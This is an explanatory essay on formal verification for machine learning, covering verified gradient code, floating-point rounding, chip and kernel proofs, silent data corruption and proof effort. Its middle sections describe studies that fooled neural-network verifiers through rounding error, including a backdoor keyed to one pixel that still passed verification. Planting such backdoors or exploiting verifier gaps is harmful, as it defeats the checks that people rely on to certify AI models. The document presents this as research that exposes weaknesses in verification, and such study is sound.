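Certigrad works on stochastic computation graphs, which break a calculation into nodes. Each node either computes a value from earlier nodes or draws a random number from a distribution that those nodes determine. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the sum of the final nodes' values, averaged over all the random draws.

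Suppose a graph draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is z². The average cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. In a realistic graph nobody can compute the average exactly, so the program draws a sample and estimates the gradient from it. Since z equals θ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero, the estimate is 2(θ + ε). At θ = 3, a draw of ε = 0.5 gives 7 and a draw of ε = −0.5 gives 5. Over many draws the estimates average 6, the true gradient.

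Certigrad's main theorem generalises this to every graph that the system accepts:

```
E[ bprop(g, θ, X) ] = ∇_θ E[ cost(g, X) ]
```

The left side is the average of what the gradient code returns for graph g, weights θ and random node values X. The right side is the true gradient of the average cost. When the two are equal, statisticians call the estimate unbiased. If a programmer forgot the factor of 2 in the example, the estimates would average 3. Training would still reduce the error, but at half the speed, and nobody looking at a plot of the error would suspect a bug. But the theorem would be false, so it could not be proved.

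The theorem does not limit how widely the estimates scatter around the right value, and estimates that scatter too widely are useless for training. It also does not cover the code that uses the gradients to update the weights.

Selsam and colleagues began with gradient code that always returned zero and used the failing proof to work out what to add. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results, and found two errors in a short piece of code while proving it equivalent to the simple one. The proof also revealed conditions missing from the specification, such as that each node must have a unique name and that the relevant derivatives and integrals must exist. No algorithm can decide some of these conditions for every graph, so the team wrote a program that tries to prove them for a given model, and used it on the one they trained.

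They did not build the real numbers and integrals from first principles, and instead assumed the standard facts about them as axioms. This saves a great deal of work, but one false axiom makes everything provable. The harmless-looking axiom that x/x = 1 for every x, including zero, is enough:

```
0 = 0·1 = 0·(0/0) = (0·0)/0 = 0/0 = 1
```

The first draft's axioms did leave out conditions of this kind. Repairing them added conditions to the theorem but did not change the program.

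The program that ran also differed from the program in the proof. Selsam and colleagues replaced real numbers with floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers store, and used Eigen, a library that nobody had proved correct, for the matrix arithmetic. Both belong to the trusted base, as does the routine that draws from a normal distribution. On a small image model running on two processor cores, Certigrad reduced the error at the same rate as Google's TensorFlow and took 7 per cent longer for each pass through the data. The proofs don't slow the program, because Lean checks them once, during development. But most of the running time goes into multiplying matrices, so Certigrad's speed depended on the unproved library.

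### TorchLean's shared graph

Certigrad's theorem was about training. To prove something about a finished network, people usually export it from the library that trained it, often PyTorch, into an exchange format that a separate verification tool can read. Each conversion can change the network slightly. An exporter that records one run of the program may miss a branch that the run did not take, and two tools may pad the edges of an image differently. The verifier can then produce a valid proof about a network that differs from the one in use.

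George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, address this by giving the network a single definition in Lean, which they use for running it, training it and proving things about it. The definition is a graph of operations, each with a fixed mathematical meaning. Here is a tiny one with a single weight w:

```
a = w · x
b = a + 0.5
y = max(b, 0)
```

With w = 2 and x = 0.3, this graph outputs 1.1. Training needs the derivative of y with respect to w, which we get by working backwards through the same three lines. Since b is positive, y rises one for one with b, b rises one for one with a, and a rises by 0.3 for each unit of w, so the derivative is 0.3. For verification, x can stand for a range of values. If w is still 2 and x lies between −1 and 1, then a lies between −2 and 2, b between −1.5 and 2.5, and y between 0 and 2.5. This proves no input in the range produces an output above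 2.5.

George and colleagues proved that, for every graph built from supported operations, the backward calculation gives the exact derivative of the function the graph defines. The proof combines a derivative rule for each operation, and needs extra conditions at points such as b = 0 in the example, where max(b, 0) has a corner and no derivative. As in Certigrad, the theorem is about real numbers. TorchLean also includes each array's dimensions in its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines arrays of incompatible shapes before it can run.

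Because each operation's meaning is separate from the kind of number it works on, the same graph can use several kinds of arithmetic.

| Arithmetic | Purpose | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | Theorems about gradients and about the network as a formula | That rounding on the machine does not matter |
| Real numbers, rounded after each operation | Theorems that limit the rounding error | That the machine rounds in this way, with no overflow |
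| Bit-by-bit 32-bit arithmetic, defined in Lean | Running the network with fully specified rounding | That the chip follows the same definition |
| Lean's built-in 32-bit numbers | Fast running | Arithmetic that Lean's logic cannot examine |
| Routines on a graphics processor | Running larger networks | The routines, their compilers and the chip |

George and colleagues proved that the bit-by-bit arithmetic agrees with the rounded-real model for the core operations, as long as no result overflows or is undefined. This makes it possible to prove a bound on the rounding error and apply it to a program that runs. However, the bit-by-bit arithmetic is slow. In one experiment on designing a controller, a search step that took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took about 1,212 seconds with it, roughly 80,000 times as long.

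The faster modes are therefore tempting even for checking. To check a set of standard verification problems on handwritten digits, TorchLean used a Python script to convert the files, then recomputed the bounds with Lean's built-in numbers. The paper describes these results as "Lean-verified", but they depend on arithmetic outside Lean's logic, so they are weaker evidence than the theorem about derivatives.

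### Compilers and kernels

TorchLean can run a network on GPU kernels, including those in Nvidia's libraries, but treats them as trusted interfaces. For each operation, George and colleagues assume that the kernel's output is approximately what the operation's definition gives in 32-bit arithmetic. They list what this depends on, including the layout of the data in memory, whether two arrays overlap, the rounding mode and the order of additions. Where they have tested the agreement without proving it, they record it as an assumption.

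Attention, the operation with which a language model combines information from different parts of a text, shows what a kernel proof involves. For scores s_i and values v_i, attention computes

```
( Σ exp(s_i) · v_i ) / ( Σ exp(s_i) )
```

A direct implementation of attention stores a very large table of scores. The widely used FlashAttention kernels process the text in blocks and keep running totals of the sums in the numerator and denominator, so they never store the whole table. For real numbers, the two methods give the same answer because the terms of a sum can be grouped in any way. TorchLean contains theorems of this kind, which state that block-by-block attention equals the plain definition. They show that the method is correct, but not that a particular kernel implements it correctly. Thousands of threads run a kernel at once, so a proof about the kernel would also have to show that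 no thread overwrites data another still needs.

Compilers for machine learning raise a similar problem, since they rewrite a network's graph to make it run faster before producing machine instructions. ATL, a small language for array programs, has a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the loops it produces compute what the source program defines. TensorRight can automatically prove many of the graph rewrites in Google's XLA compiler correct for arrays of every size. These proofs cover parts of the translation, but no comparable proof covers all of it, from a large model's source code to the instructions that run on a graphics processor. CompCert, a verified compiler, has provided such a proof for ordinary C programs for years.

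### Why a proof about real numbers can fail

Rearranging a sum is the obvious way to make it faster, and it is where proofs about real numbers go wrong. A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits of precision. Near 100,000,000, that leaves a gap of 8 between one number that the machine can store and the next. There is no 100,000,001, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again:

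```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

A proof over real numbers shows that the answer is 1 in both cases, and is wrong about the first program.

Engineers can allow for this by proving that the code's result is within some distance δ of the exact one. This can give a useful bound for a single pass through a network. It usually won't for a whole training run, because each step starts from the slightly wrong weights left by the previous step. If a step can enlarge an existing error by a factor of 1.001, the worst-case bound grows by a factor of about 10^43 over 100,000 steps. Proving each step accurate separately is more practical. Alternatively, the specification can define the algorithm in floating-point arithmetic, with a fixed order for every sum, and require the code to match it bit for bit.

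Researchers have used rounding to defeat tools that prove properties of trained networks. A typical property is robustness, meaning that changing each pixel of an image by at most ε never changes the network's answer. MIPVerify is a complete verifier, so in theory it either proves the property or finds an image that breaks it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the verifier MIPVerify using small image classifiers trained to be robust. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, and used the verifier to find the permitted variation that came closest to changing the network's answer. They then added tiny random changes, at most two ten-millionths per pixel at a time, until rounding errors changed the real program's answer. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five PyTorch implementations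 of the same network, and found a violation of the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest implementation, which has larger rounding errors than the others, failed in half of its 64 cases.

These images are almost exactly at the limit of what MIPVerify would certify, so the result does not suggest that robust networks often fail in ordinary use. Jia and Rinard argue that adding a safety margin, such as verifying for ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, does not guarantee robustness, because someone who designs the network can make the rounding error matter far more.

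Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that a designer can build a network that exploits a verifier's rounding errors. Their network has a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2^54. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, which is mathematically correct. The solver inside MIPVerify can add the 1 before subtracting ω, which gives 0 because a 64-bit floating-point number cannot hold 2^54 + 1. The verifier then treats the neuron as always off and misses any behavior it controls. MIPVerify gave the wrong verdict for every setting that Zombori and colleagues tried, with three different solvers.

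A weight of 2^54 would be easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over many layers. Fifty weights of about 2.1 multiply to the same number. They also used the construction to add a backdoor to an ordinary digit classifier, triggered by a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner. That pixel is black in every image of the dataset. The altered network passed verification exactly as the original did. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others exist. If a regulator ever certifies networks that companies submit, whoever chooses the weights may want to fool the verifier.

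### How verifiers deal with rounding

One response is to make the verifier account for its own rounding errors. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact value must lie between them. The limits also have to allow for rounding in the network, which depends on how the network is run. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to a faster convolution method or to 16-bit numbers would invalidate such a proof or require a new analysis, and they ask verifier developers to state which implementations their results cover.

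In 2025, researchers built networks that behave normally on some machines and swap their two answers on another, depending on how each machine does its arithmetic. These networks misled every sound verifier that the researchers knew of, meaning verifiers that should never report a false property as proved. The verifiers were sound for the network as a mathematical formula, but the machines' arithmetic did not match that formula exactly. TorchLean names the arithmetic in each theorem and lists its match with the hardware as a separate assumption. That assumption may be false, but a reviewer can see what to test.

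Another response is to change the network so that rounding cannot affect the result. Suppose every weight and every intermediate value is a multiple of 1/16. Each product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is each sum of products. If the machine's error is always below 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer, whatever the order of additions. The verifier and the running program then compute the same result. Developers already do something similar when they store weights at low precision to save memory, but Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had done much less work on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

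### Anthropic's three faults

Faults in the software behind commercial models show which theorems are worth proving. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September of that year. Benchmarks and small trial releases had not revealed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

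One fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers. Proving that the routing code sends every short request to a server in the short-request pool would have caught the fault, whereas proving that every server computes its network perfectly would not. The routing proof needs no knowledge of neural networks and is well within reach of existing tools.

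Another fault was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to a token (a word or part of a word) that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters. Trying to prove that the optimization never changes the probabilities, under any setting the server accepts, would have exposed the fault, but a proof that assumed the correct setting would have remained valid throughout the incident.

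The remaining fault involved the step that selects each token. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software discards the unlikely ones and chooses at random from the rest. The most probable token should never be discarded, but in December 2024 Anthropic found that the software sometimes dropped it on TPUs.

The model's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler ran some operations at 32 bits because the chip is faster at that precision. Different parts of the program then gave different results for which token was the most probable. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.4005 and 0.4010, which both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one operation finds the maximum at 32 bits, it gets 0.4010. If another operation then keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that maximum, it discards both.

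The required property is that the set of tokens the software keeps always contains the most probable one. Someone could have proved this about the source code, on the usual assumption that each number has one value, and the software would still have dropped that token. A proof that the compiler follows its own rules would not have caught the problem either, because the extra precision was documented behaviour, switched on by default. To catch it, a proof about the source code would have had to allow any operation to run at either precision. The property is false under that assumption, so the attempt to prove it would have failed at the comparison.

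Anthropic worked around the problem, and in late August 2025 replaced the workaround with what it believed was a proper repair. This exposed a compiler fault that the workaround had been hiding. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of those tokens. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results. Whether the failures appeared depended on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

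No proof about the source code could have revealed this bug, since the source code was correct. A proof that the compiler was correct, or that the compiled code for this one operation was, would have revealed it, because either would have covered every batch size. The specification would also have needed care, since a method that lost the best token could still satisfy a promise to return most of the top tokens. Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency and switched to the exact method, which is also much easier to specify.

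### Why identical prompts give different answers

A language model often produces different text for the same prompt, even when it is set to always choose the most probable token, which should make its answers repeatable. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues published an explanation, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines.

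The same prompt can produce different outputs from the same language model. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in the load on the server. The server processes requests in batches, which grow when more people are using it. A kernel may split its sums differently for a batch of 3 than for a batch of 30, which changes how they round. A prompt's result can therefore depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. The difference is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the text. Many engineers instead blamed parallel hardware, because threads finish in an unpredictable order and sums accumulated in that order can round differently. The researchers accept that this can happen but argue that a typical pass through a language model contains no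 operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

A proof over real numbers cannot detect this, because all the ways of splitting a sum are equal there. A proof that each kernel is accurate to within δ would also hold, since every one of the differing results may be accurate enough. Even a proof that the server is deterministic, always giving the same outputs for the same batch, would be true and of no use to a user who cannot see the rest of the batch. The theorem that excludes the problem is batch invariance:

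```
for every prompt x and all batches B and B' that contain x:
    output for x in B = output for x in B', bit for bit
```

Horace He and colleagues wrote kernels that keep the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, at some loss of speed. They established this by design and testing, without a machine-checked proof. A proof looks feasible, because it would only have to show that each output comes from the same operations in the same order, without bounding any rounding error.

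Repeatability also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on text it has just generated, and usually one program generates the text while another computes the gradients. If the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, the model is in effect learning from the output of a slightly different model, and training can become unstable. When Thinking Machines made the two programs agree exactly, training was stable without the usual statistical correction. The gradient theorems in Certigrad and TorchLean do not cover this problem, because each concerns one program. A theorem that did would have to show that both programs assign the same probabilities, to the last bit, for all weights and texts.

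## Verifying the chips, and the faults a design proof cannot exclude

Proofs about training and inference code assume that the chip does its arithmetic correctly. Engineers can prove this assumption for some parts of a chip's design, and processor companies have been doing so since the 1990s. But a proof about the design cannot rule out faults that arise in the physical chip.

### From gates to a theorem

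A digital circuit consists of gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. The simplest circuit for adding two bits a and b has two gates:

```
s = a XOR b     (1 if exactly one input is 1)
c = a AND b     (1 if both inputs are 1)
```

The specification is 2c + s = a + b, and it holds for all four possible inputs. If a designer had typed OR instead of XOR, the inputs a = b = 1 would give s = 1 and c = 1, so 2c + s would be 3 rather than 2, and the check would fail.

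Engineers write larger designs in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which defines what each of the chip's small internal stores holds after every tick of the clock. Software translates this into gates. To prove something about the result, engineers use three main methods:

- In equivalence checking, a tool feeds the same unknown inputs to the design and to a reference model, often a C program, and searches for an input on which their outputs differ.
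- In model checking, a tool explores the states that the circuit can reach over time and looks for one that violates a property, such as "two operations never write to the same place at once".
- In theorem proving, an engineer supplies the argument and a proof assistant checks it. The specification can then refer directly to real numbers, with no need for a second program.

Automatic tools handle many adders but tend to get stuck on multipliers. Pouarz and Agrawal, in *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, describe how they got past this on processors from the chip designer Arm. To prove that a circuit multiplies a by b correctly, they let b be anything but allowed a only two binary digits, which the tool could handle. They then allowed a one more digit at a time. If the new digit is a_N and the digits already covered make up the number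 a′, then

```
(a_N · 2^N + a′) · b  =  a_N · 2^N · b  +  a′ · b
```

The previous step has shown that the circuit computes a′ · b correctly, so the tool only has to check what the new digit adds. This is the same kind of induction as in the proof about "insert". For 64-bit floating-point numbers, the verification took 99 separate runs and about four hours.

### Division, from the Pentium to the Core i7

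Division is harder still, and a mistake in it turned chip companies towards proof. Intel's Pentium processor did long division in base 4, with digits from −2 to 2. Write d for the divisor, r for the current remainder and q for the next digit of the answer. Each step is:

```
new r = 4r − q · d
```

Negative digits let the chip correct a guess that was slightly too high, so it can choose q from a lookup table using only the leading bits of r and d. This works as long as r stays between −2/3 · d and 2/3 · d, because the remaining digits add up to at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3. A correctness proof must therefore show that if r is within these limits, the digit from the table keeps the new r within them.

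Suppose d = 1 and r = 0.65, so 4r = 2.6. The digit 2 leaves a remainder of 0.6, which is within the limits. If the table gave 0 here, the remainder would be 2.6, and no later digits could make up the difference. In the Pentium, a few table entries near the upper limit did hold 0 when they should have held 2. Anyone attempting the induction proof on the actual table would have failed at those entries.

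Intel's tests missed the bad entries because few pairs of numbers lead to one, and those that do usually produce several correct digits first. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, and the Pentium gave 1.33374. The error became public in 1994 and cost Intel $475 million. Testing every case is impractical. Pouarz and Agrawal estimate that simulating an operation on every pair of numbers would take 150 days of processor time, even if the numbers were only 16 bits long.

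*Correctness of the AMDK86 Floating Point Division Algorithm* proves that an AMD processor's division algorithm returns p/d, rounded in whichever of six ways the program requested, for all allowed p and d with d not zero. It also proves that every intermediate result fits the space that the hardware provides for it. These theorems concern the algorithm, and engineers have since applied the same approach to circuits. The method that Russinoff (2020) describes in *Formal Verification of Arithmetic RTL* translates a circuit design into the language of a theorem prover, and engineers have used it on dividers and other arithmetic units in Intel and Arm processors. In 2023, a team that split the problem into smaller cases reported proving a 64-bit floating-point divider correct in seven and a half hours of computing, which has to be repeated only if the design changes.

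Intel went furthest with its Core i7. A processor breaks each instruction in a program into simpler microinstructions, and the Core i7's execution cluster carries out more than 2,700 kinds of them. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, describe how Intel made proof the main method of checking this cluster. It kept some simple simulation but dropped the usual large campaign of random tests. For each microinstruction, the team proved a statement of the form:

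```
assumptions about the inputs and internal state
    ⇒  result = specification(operation, operands)
```

They mostly used symbolic simulation, in which each wire carries a formula instead of a single 0 or 1. In the small adder above, the wire s would carry the formula "a XOR b", so one run covers every input. Engineers first had to split some operations, including multiplication and division, into smaller steps.

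The assumptions took a lot of work too. The Core i7 switches off the clock in idle parts of the chip to save power, so the team had to prove that about 800 conditions on its internal state always hold. Other assumptions were about neighbouring parts of the chip, which the model did not include. The team turned these into automatic checks and ran them during simulations of the whole processor, which exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict.

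The project took about twenty person-years, with a team perhaps slightly larger than one that relies on testing. Three bugs in the cluster still reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster:

| Bug | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|
| One kind of store operation signalled an event wrongly for negative infinity | The specification allowed any behaviour in that case |
| Two simultaneous messages overwrote each other | The team had not yet verified that part of the logic |
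| The chip reported the wrong type of memory fault | The cluster followed its protocol with the memory system correctly, but the protocol was wrong |

Whole-chip simulation caught two more. In one of them, the design and the specification had inherited the same out-of-date behaviour from an earlier processor, so they agreed but were both wrong. Kaivola and colleagues trace three of the five bugs to incorrect specifications and two to unfinished work. None came from a faulty proof step. This suggests that a reviewer of such a project should spend most of the time on the specification and the list of what remains unproved.

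### What proofs cover on an AI accelerator

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and Intel has applied similar methods to the circuits that do it. These circuits compute R = A · B + C, where each letter is a matrix. In *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification of Large Floating-Point Dot Product Accumulate Systolic Units*, Morini, Zorn and colleagues first proved that one entry of R always agrees with a C++ reference model, then used a symmetry to extend the result to the other entries. Swapping two columns of B and the same two columns of C should swap those columns of R. Proving this for the circuit shows that it computes every entry in a row in the same way, and a similar argument covers the other rows.

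The team found more than 20 bugs, in areas such as rounding and handling infinities. Some were so rare that random simulation would almost never have hit them. After the repairs, every proof finished in under 24 hours, so engineers can rerun them whenever they change the design to make it faster.

The reference model is built on an Intel software library that outsiders can't inspect, though Intel has compared it with other arithmetic libraries, exhaustively for small number formats. Anyone who wants to verify another company's accelerator faces a similar problem, because the theorem has to state exactly which result the matrix unit should return. That result depends on the unit's internal precision and the order in which it adds, which manufacturers often don't publish.

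Open tools are less advanced. *EquivFusion* (2026) presents a free equivalence checker that can check a design from the algorithm down to the gates, but so far only for whole-number arithmetic. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) offers ready-made circuits, already proved correct, for two number formats that AI systems use, 32-bit floating point and the 16-bit format bfloat16.

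Besides arithmetic units, an accelerator contains the logic that schedules thousands of threads, several levels of memory, links to other chips, and firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the hardware. Even Intel's model of the Core i7's execution cluster left out memory and caches and represented only the data passing to and from them. Firmware proofs exist but are uncommon. *Microcode Verification* describes how the processor company Centaur connected proofs about microcode, the small programs built into a processor, to proofs about the hardware that runs it.

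No published proof appears to cover a complete AI accelerator. Companies test the whole chip by simulation, which is very slow. Simulations of the complete Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles per second, against 2.66 billion for the real processor. Even with a large server farm, Intel could simulate a total of only a few minutes of normal running before manufacturing. To judge a company's claim that a chip is formally verified, a reader needs to know which blocks the proofs cover and what they assume about the others.

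### Complete proofs on small processors

Proofs can cover a whole processor when it is small. The Silver processor in Kumar's sorting example is first written as a design in logic, which a tool translates into Verilog while producing a proof that the translation is faithful. A group at MIT has proved a comparable chain correct, from the program down to a small processor, for a light bulb that users switch on and off over a network.

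Kumar describes Silver, a simple 32-bit processor designed for the project, as a proof of concept. It is far too small to train a large model; a data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors. But a small processor can run a proof checker, so the gatekeeper that some guaranteed-safe designs place in front of a large model could run on verified hardware long before the model itself does.

### Behaviour that the model leaves out

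The AMD theorem states which quotient the divider returns but not how long it takes. *Formally verified 32- and 64-bit integer division using double-precision floating-point arithmetic* (2022) notes that on many processors the time for a division depends on the numbers involved. Someone who can measure that time may learn something about secret numbers. In HyperQB's *Constant-Time Execution*, an automatic tool finds such a leak in a simple floating-point unit. The unit's divider takes longer on some inputs because it handles special cases, such as division by zero, separately.

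A divider can return the right quotient every time and still leak in this way. Excluding the leak takes a different theorem:

```
for all operands x and x′:  time(x) = time(x′)
```

This compares two runs of the circuit, while the theorem about quotients concerns one run at a time.

Speculative execution causes a more serious leak. When a program reaches a branch, a fast processor guesses which way it will go and runs ahead. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program's answers are still correct and a proof about them remains valid. However, data the processor read while running ahead may still be in its cache, which makes later reads of that data faster. In the Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, an attacker causes the processor to guess wrong and access secret data, then times later reads to work out what the data was. On a shared server, the secret could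 be another customer's data or a model's weights.

Engineers can extend a model once they know what it omits. After Spectre and the related Meltdown attack, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) adapted Intel's symbolic simulation to follow where data could travel inside the execution cluster. They found potential leaks that nobody at Intel had known about, even though Intel had been proving the cluster's results correct for years. But someone first had to think of checking for leaks, and the same is true of checking for physical effects such as rowhammer.

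### Defects, ageing and bit flips

A correct design can still produce a faulty chip. A manufacturing defect may leave a wire stuck at 0, and other wires fail as the chip ages. These faults are permanent, so the same error recurs whenever a calculation uses the damaged part. A bit flip, such as a stored 0 changed to a 1 by a particle from space, is temporary, and the next calculation is correct again. When any of these faults gives a wrong result without an error signal, engineers call it silent data corruption.

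Silent corruption is rare on any one machine. Google engineers reported in 2021 finding a few faulty processor cores in every several thousand machines, and *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a figure from Meta of about one affected machine in 1,000. Large training runs use so many chips that the problem occurs regularly. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Research papers from 2026 still rely on these figures, although both models are now old.

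Meta's 16,384 GPUs ran for a total of about 885,000 GPU-days, with one interruption per 147,000 GPU-days. At that rate, a single GPU would cause an interruption about every 400 years, but Meta's cluster averaged one every nine days, and a cluster of 100,000 similar GPUs would have one every day and a half. The true rate of corruption must be at least this high, since Meta could count only the cases it noticed.

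What the faults look like matters for catching them. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a detailed model of an Nvidia data-centre GPU, cut down to two of its many processing units. They fixed one wire at a time at 0 or 1 and ran 63 small test programs, which took over three million hours of simulation. About 28,000 cases ended in a hang or an error signal, and about 25,000 gave wrong output silently. Across those silent cases, the wrong values divided as follows:

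| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero in place of the right number | 50.7% |
| An ordinary but incorrect number | 48.3% |
| Infinity, or the special value "not a number" | 1.0% |

Training software often checks for infinities and "not a number" values, because they soon ruin a run. These results suggest that this check misses nearly all wrong values, though one fault can produce many of them and the check needs to catch only one to detect the fault. The shares come from simulated faults in small programs, so they are not rates an operator should expect in a data centre.

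A wrong value on one chip can affect the whole model, because the chips in a training run repeatedly combine their gradients. When it does, the run produces the wrong weights, even though the theorem that the training program produces the right weights θ_T is still true of the program.

### Catching faults while the system runs

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each number. In the common type, these can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Engineers can prove that the correction circuit works, and *Verifying Non-friendly Formal Verification Designs* (2024) reports a proof for 32-bit data that took 5.7 seconds. The proof assumes that no more bits flip than the code can handle, so its guarantee does not hold when more do. It also covers only numbers that were correct when they entered the memory. If a faulty multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory will store it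 without detecting the error.

An operator can catch calculation errors by running each calculation twice and comparing the results. This doubles the computation, and correcting an error by majority vote triples it, as Tung and colleagues point out. The copies should run on different chips, since a chip with a permanent defect may produce the same wrong result twice. They also have to round identically, or harmless differences will look like faults.

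Matrix products allow a much cheaper check. Take:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     A · B = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |             | 43  50 |
```

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by B gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the product, 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the column (11, 15) gives 41 and 93, the row sums of the product.

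Suppose a fault turns the 43 into 0. The first column then adds up to 19 instead of 62, and the second row adds up to 50 instead of 93, so the error is in the second row and first column. Both sums are short by 43, so the software can restore the right number without repeating the multiplication.

Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and the two checks add 2n². At n = 4,096 that is an extra 0.05 per cent, plus some additions. In exact arithmetic, the checks can easily be proved to find and repair any single wrong entry. The theorem holds even on a faulty chip, as long as the chip gets at most one entry wrong and computes the checksums correctly. How often a chip fails to meet these conditions has to be estimated as a probability.

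Errors in several entries can cancel out. If a fault adds 5 to two diagonally opposite entries of this product and subtracts 5 from the other two, every row and column sum stays the same. Multiplying the rows and columns by random numbers before adding them makes this unlikely. Rounding is a bigger difficulty, because the checksum and the product add their terms in different orders and rarely agree exactly. The software has to accept small differences, so it misses any error smaller than the allowed difference. Tung and colleagues found that faults changed the least significant bits of a number most often, so many real errors may be this small.

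## Proof effort, and what changes when AI writes the proofs

Most of the proofs described so far cover small programs or single parts of a chip, because experts wrote them by hand, which is slow. The usual benchmark for proof effort is seL4, the operating-system kernel that Russell and colleagues pointed to as a foundation for AI systems. In 2026, two researchers had AI agents write most of a proof about a kernel of similar size in about three months, so older estimates of how much work verification takes are now poor guides.

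### What seL4 cost

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. seL4 is a very small kernel that handles only the tasks that need that control, such as switching between programs and deciding which memory each may use. It leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Its main theorem, which a team in Australia proved in 2009, states that a formal specification allows every behaviour of the C code. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) points out that this rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. The original proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, and the kernel's assembly and start-up code were correct. According to *PROMISE* (2026), the project's repository also contains proofs about access control, information flow and the compiled program.

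Gernot Heiser, whose research group built seL4, writes in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a post on his blog microkerneldude, that verifying the kernel's roughly 8,500 lines of code took 11 person-years and 165,000 lines of handwritten proof. That is about 770 lines of code per person-year. People often give higher figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, but the first includes nine person-years spent on libraries that other projects can reuse, and the second includes proof generated by software.

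That effort went into a program whose designers planned to verify it. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, said in a 2014 interview with MIRI, a research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, that code designed without proof in mind would take significantly more effort to verify. He thought it unlikely that anyone would attempt a comparable proof for such code at the time, though he thought this might change in five to ten years.

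Some later proofs about seL4 took much less effort. To prove integrity, which means that a program cannot change data it has no right to change, the team worked only with the specification, not the C code. Since the code does nothing that the specification forbids, the result holds for the code too. Klein put the effort at one-twentieth of that for the original proof.

Good design can also make a proof smaller. Suppose only one component of a device is allowed to write to a log file. Proving that no other component ever writes to it means examining them all. Klein would instead put a small filter in front of the file system to refuse other components' requests to write to the log. Only the filter then needs a new proof, as long as the kernel stops other components from bypassing it.

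A proof covers one version of a program, so every change to the code requires more proof work. The seL4 team's 2009 paper describes a new system call that took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another change, to how programs reply to messages, affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke facts that the whole proof relied on, and re-proving took about a person-year. *PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026) cites a similar experience with scheduling proofs, where conceptually simple changes to a model took dozens of person-hours. Developers change machine-learning libraries every day, so a team verifying one would have to update its proofs continually.

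### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Researchers often compare verification projects by the number of lines of proof they needed per line of code. Heiser collected the sizes of several verified systems, in thousands of lines:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
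| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 |

CertiKOS looks more efficient than seL4 if we divide proof effort by code size, but half as efficient if we divide it by specification size. Heiser considers the ratio of effort to code meaningless, because one program can have many specifications. For example, proving that a sorting function returns an ordered list takes less work than proving that it also returns the same numbers it received, even though the code is the same.

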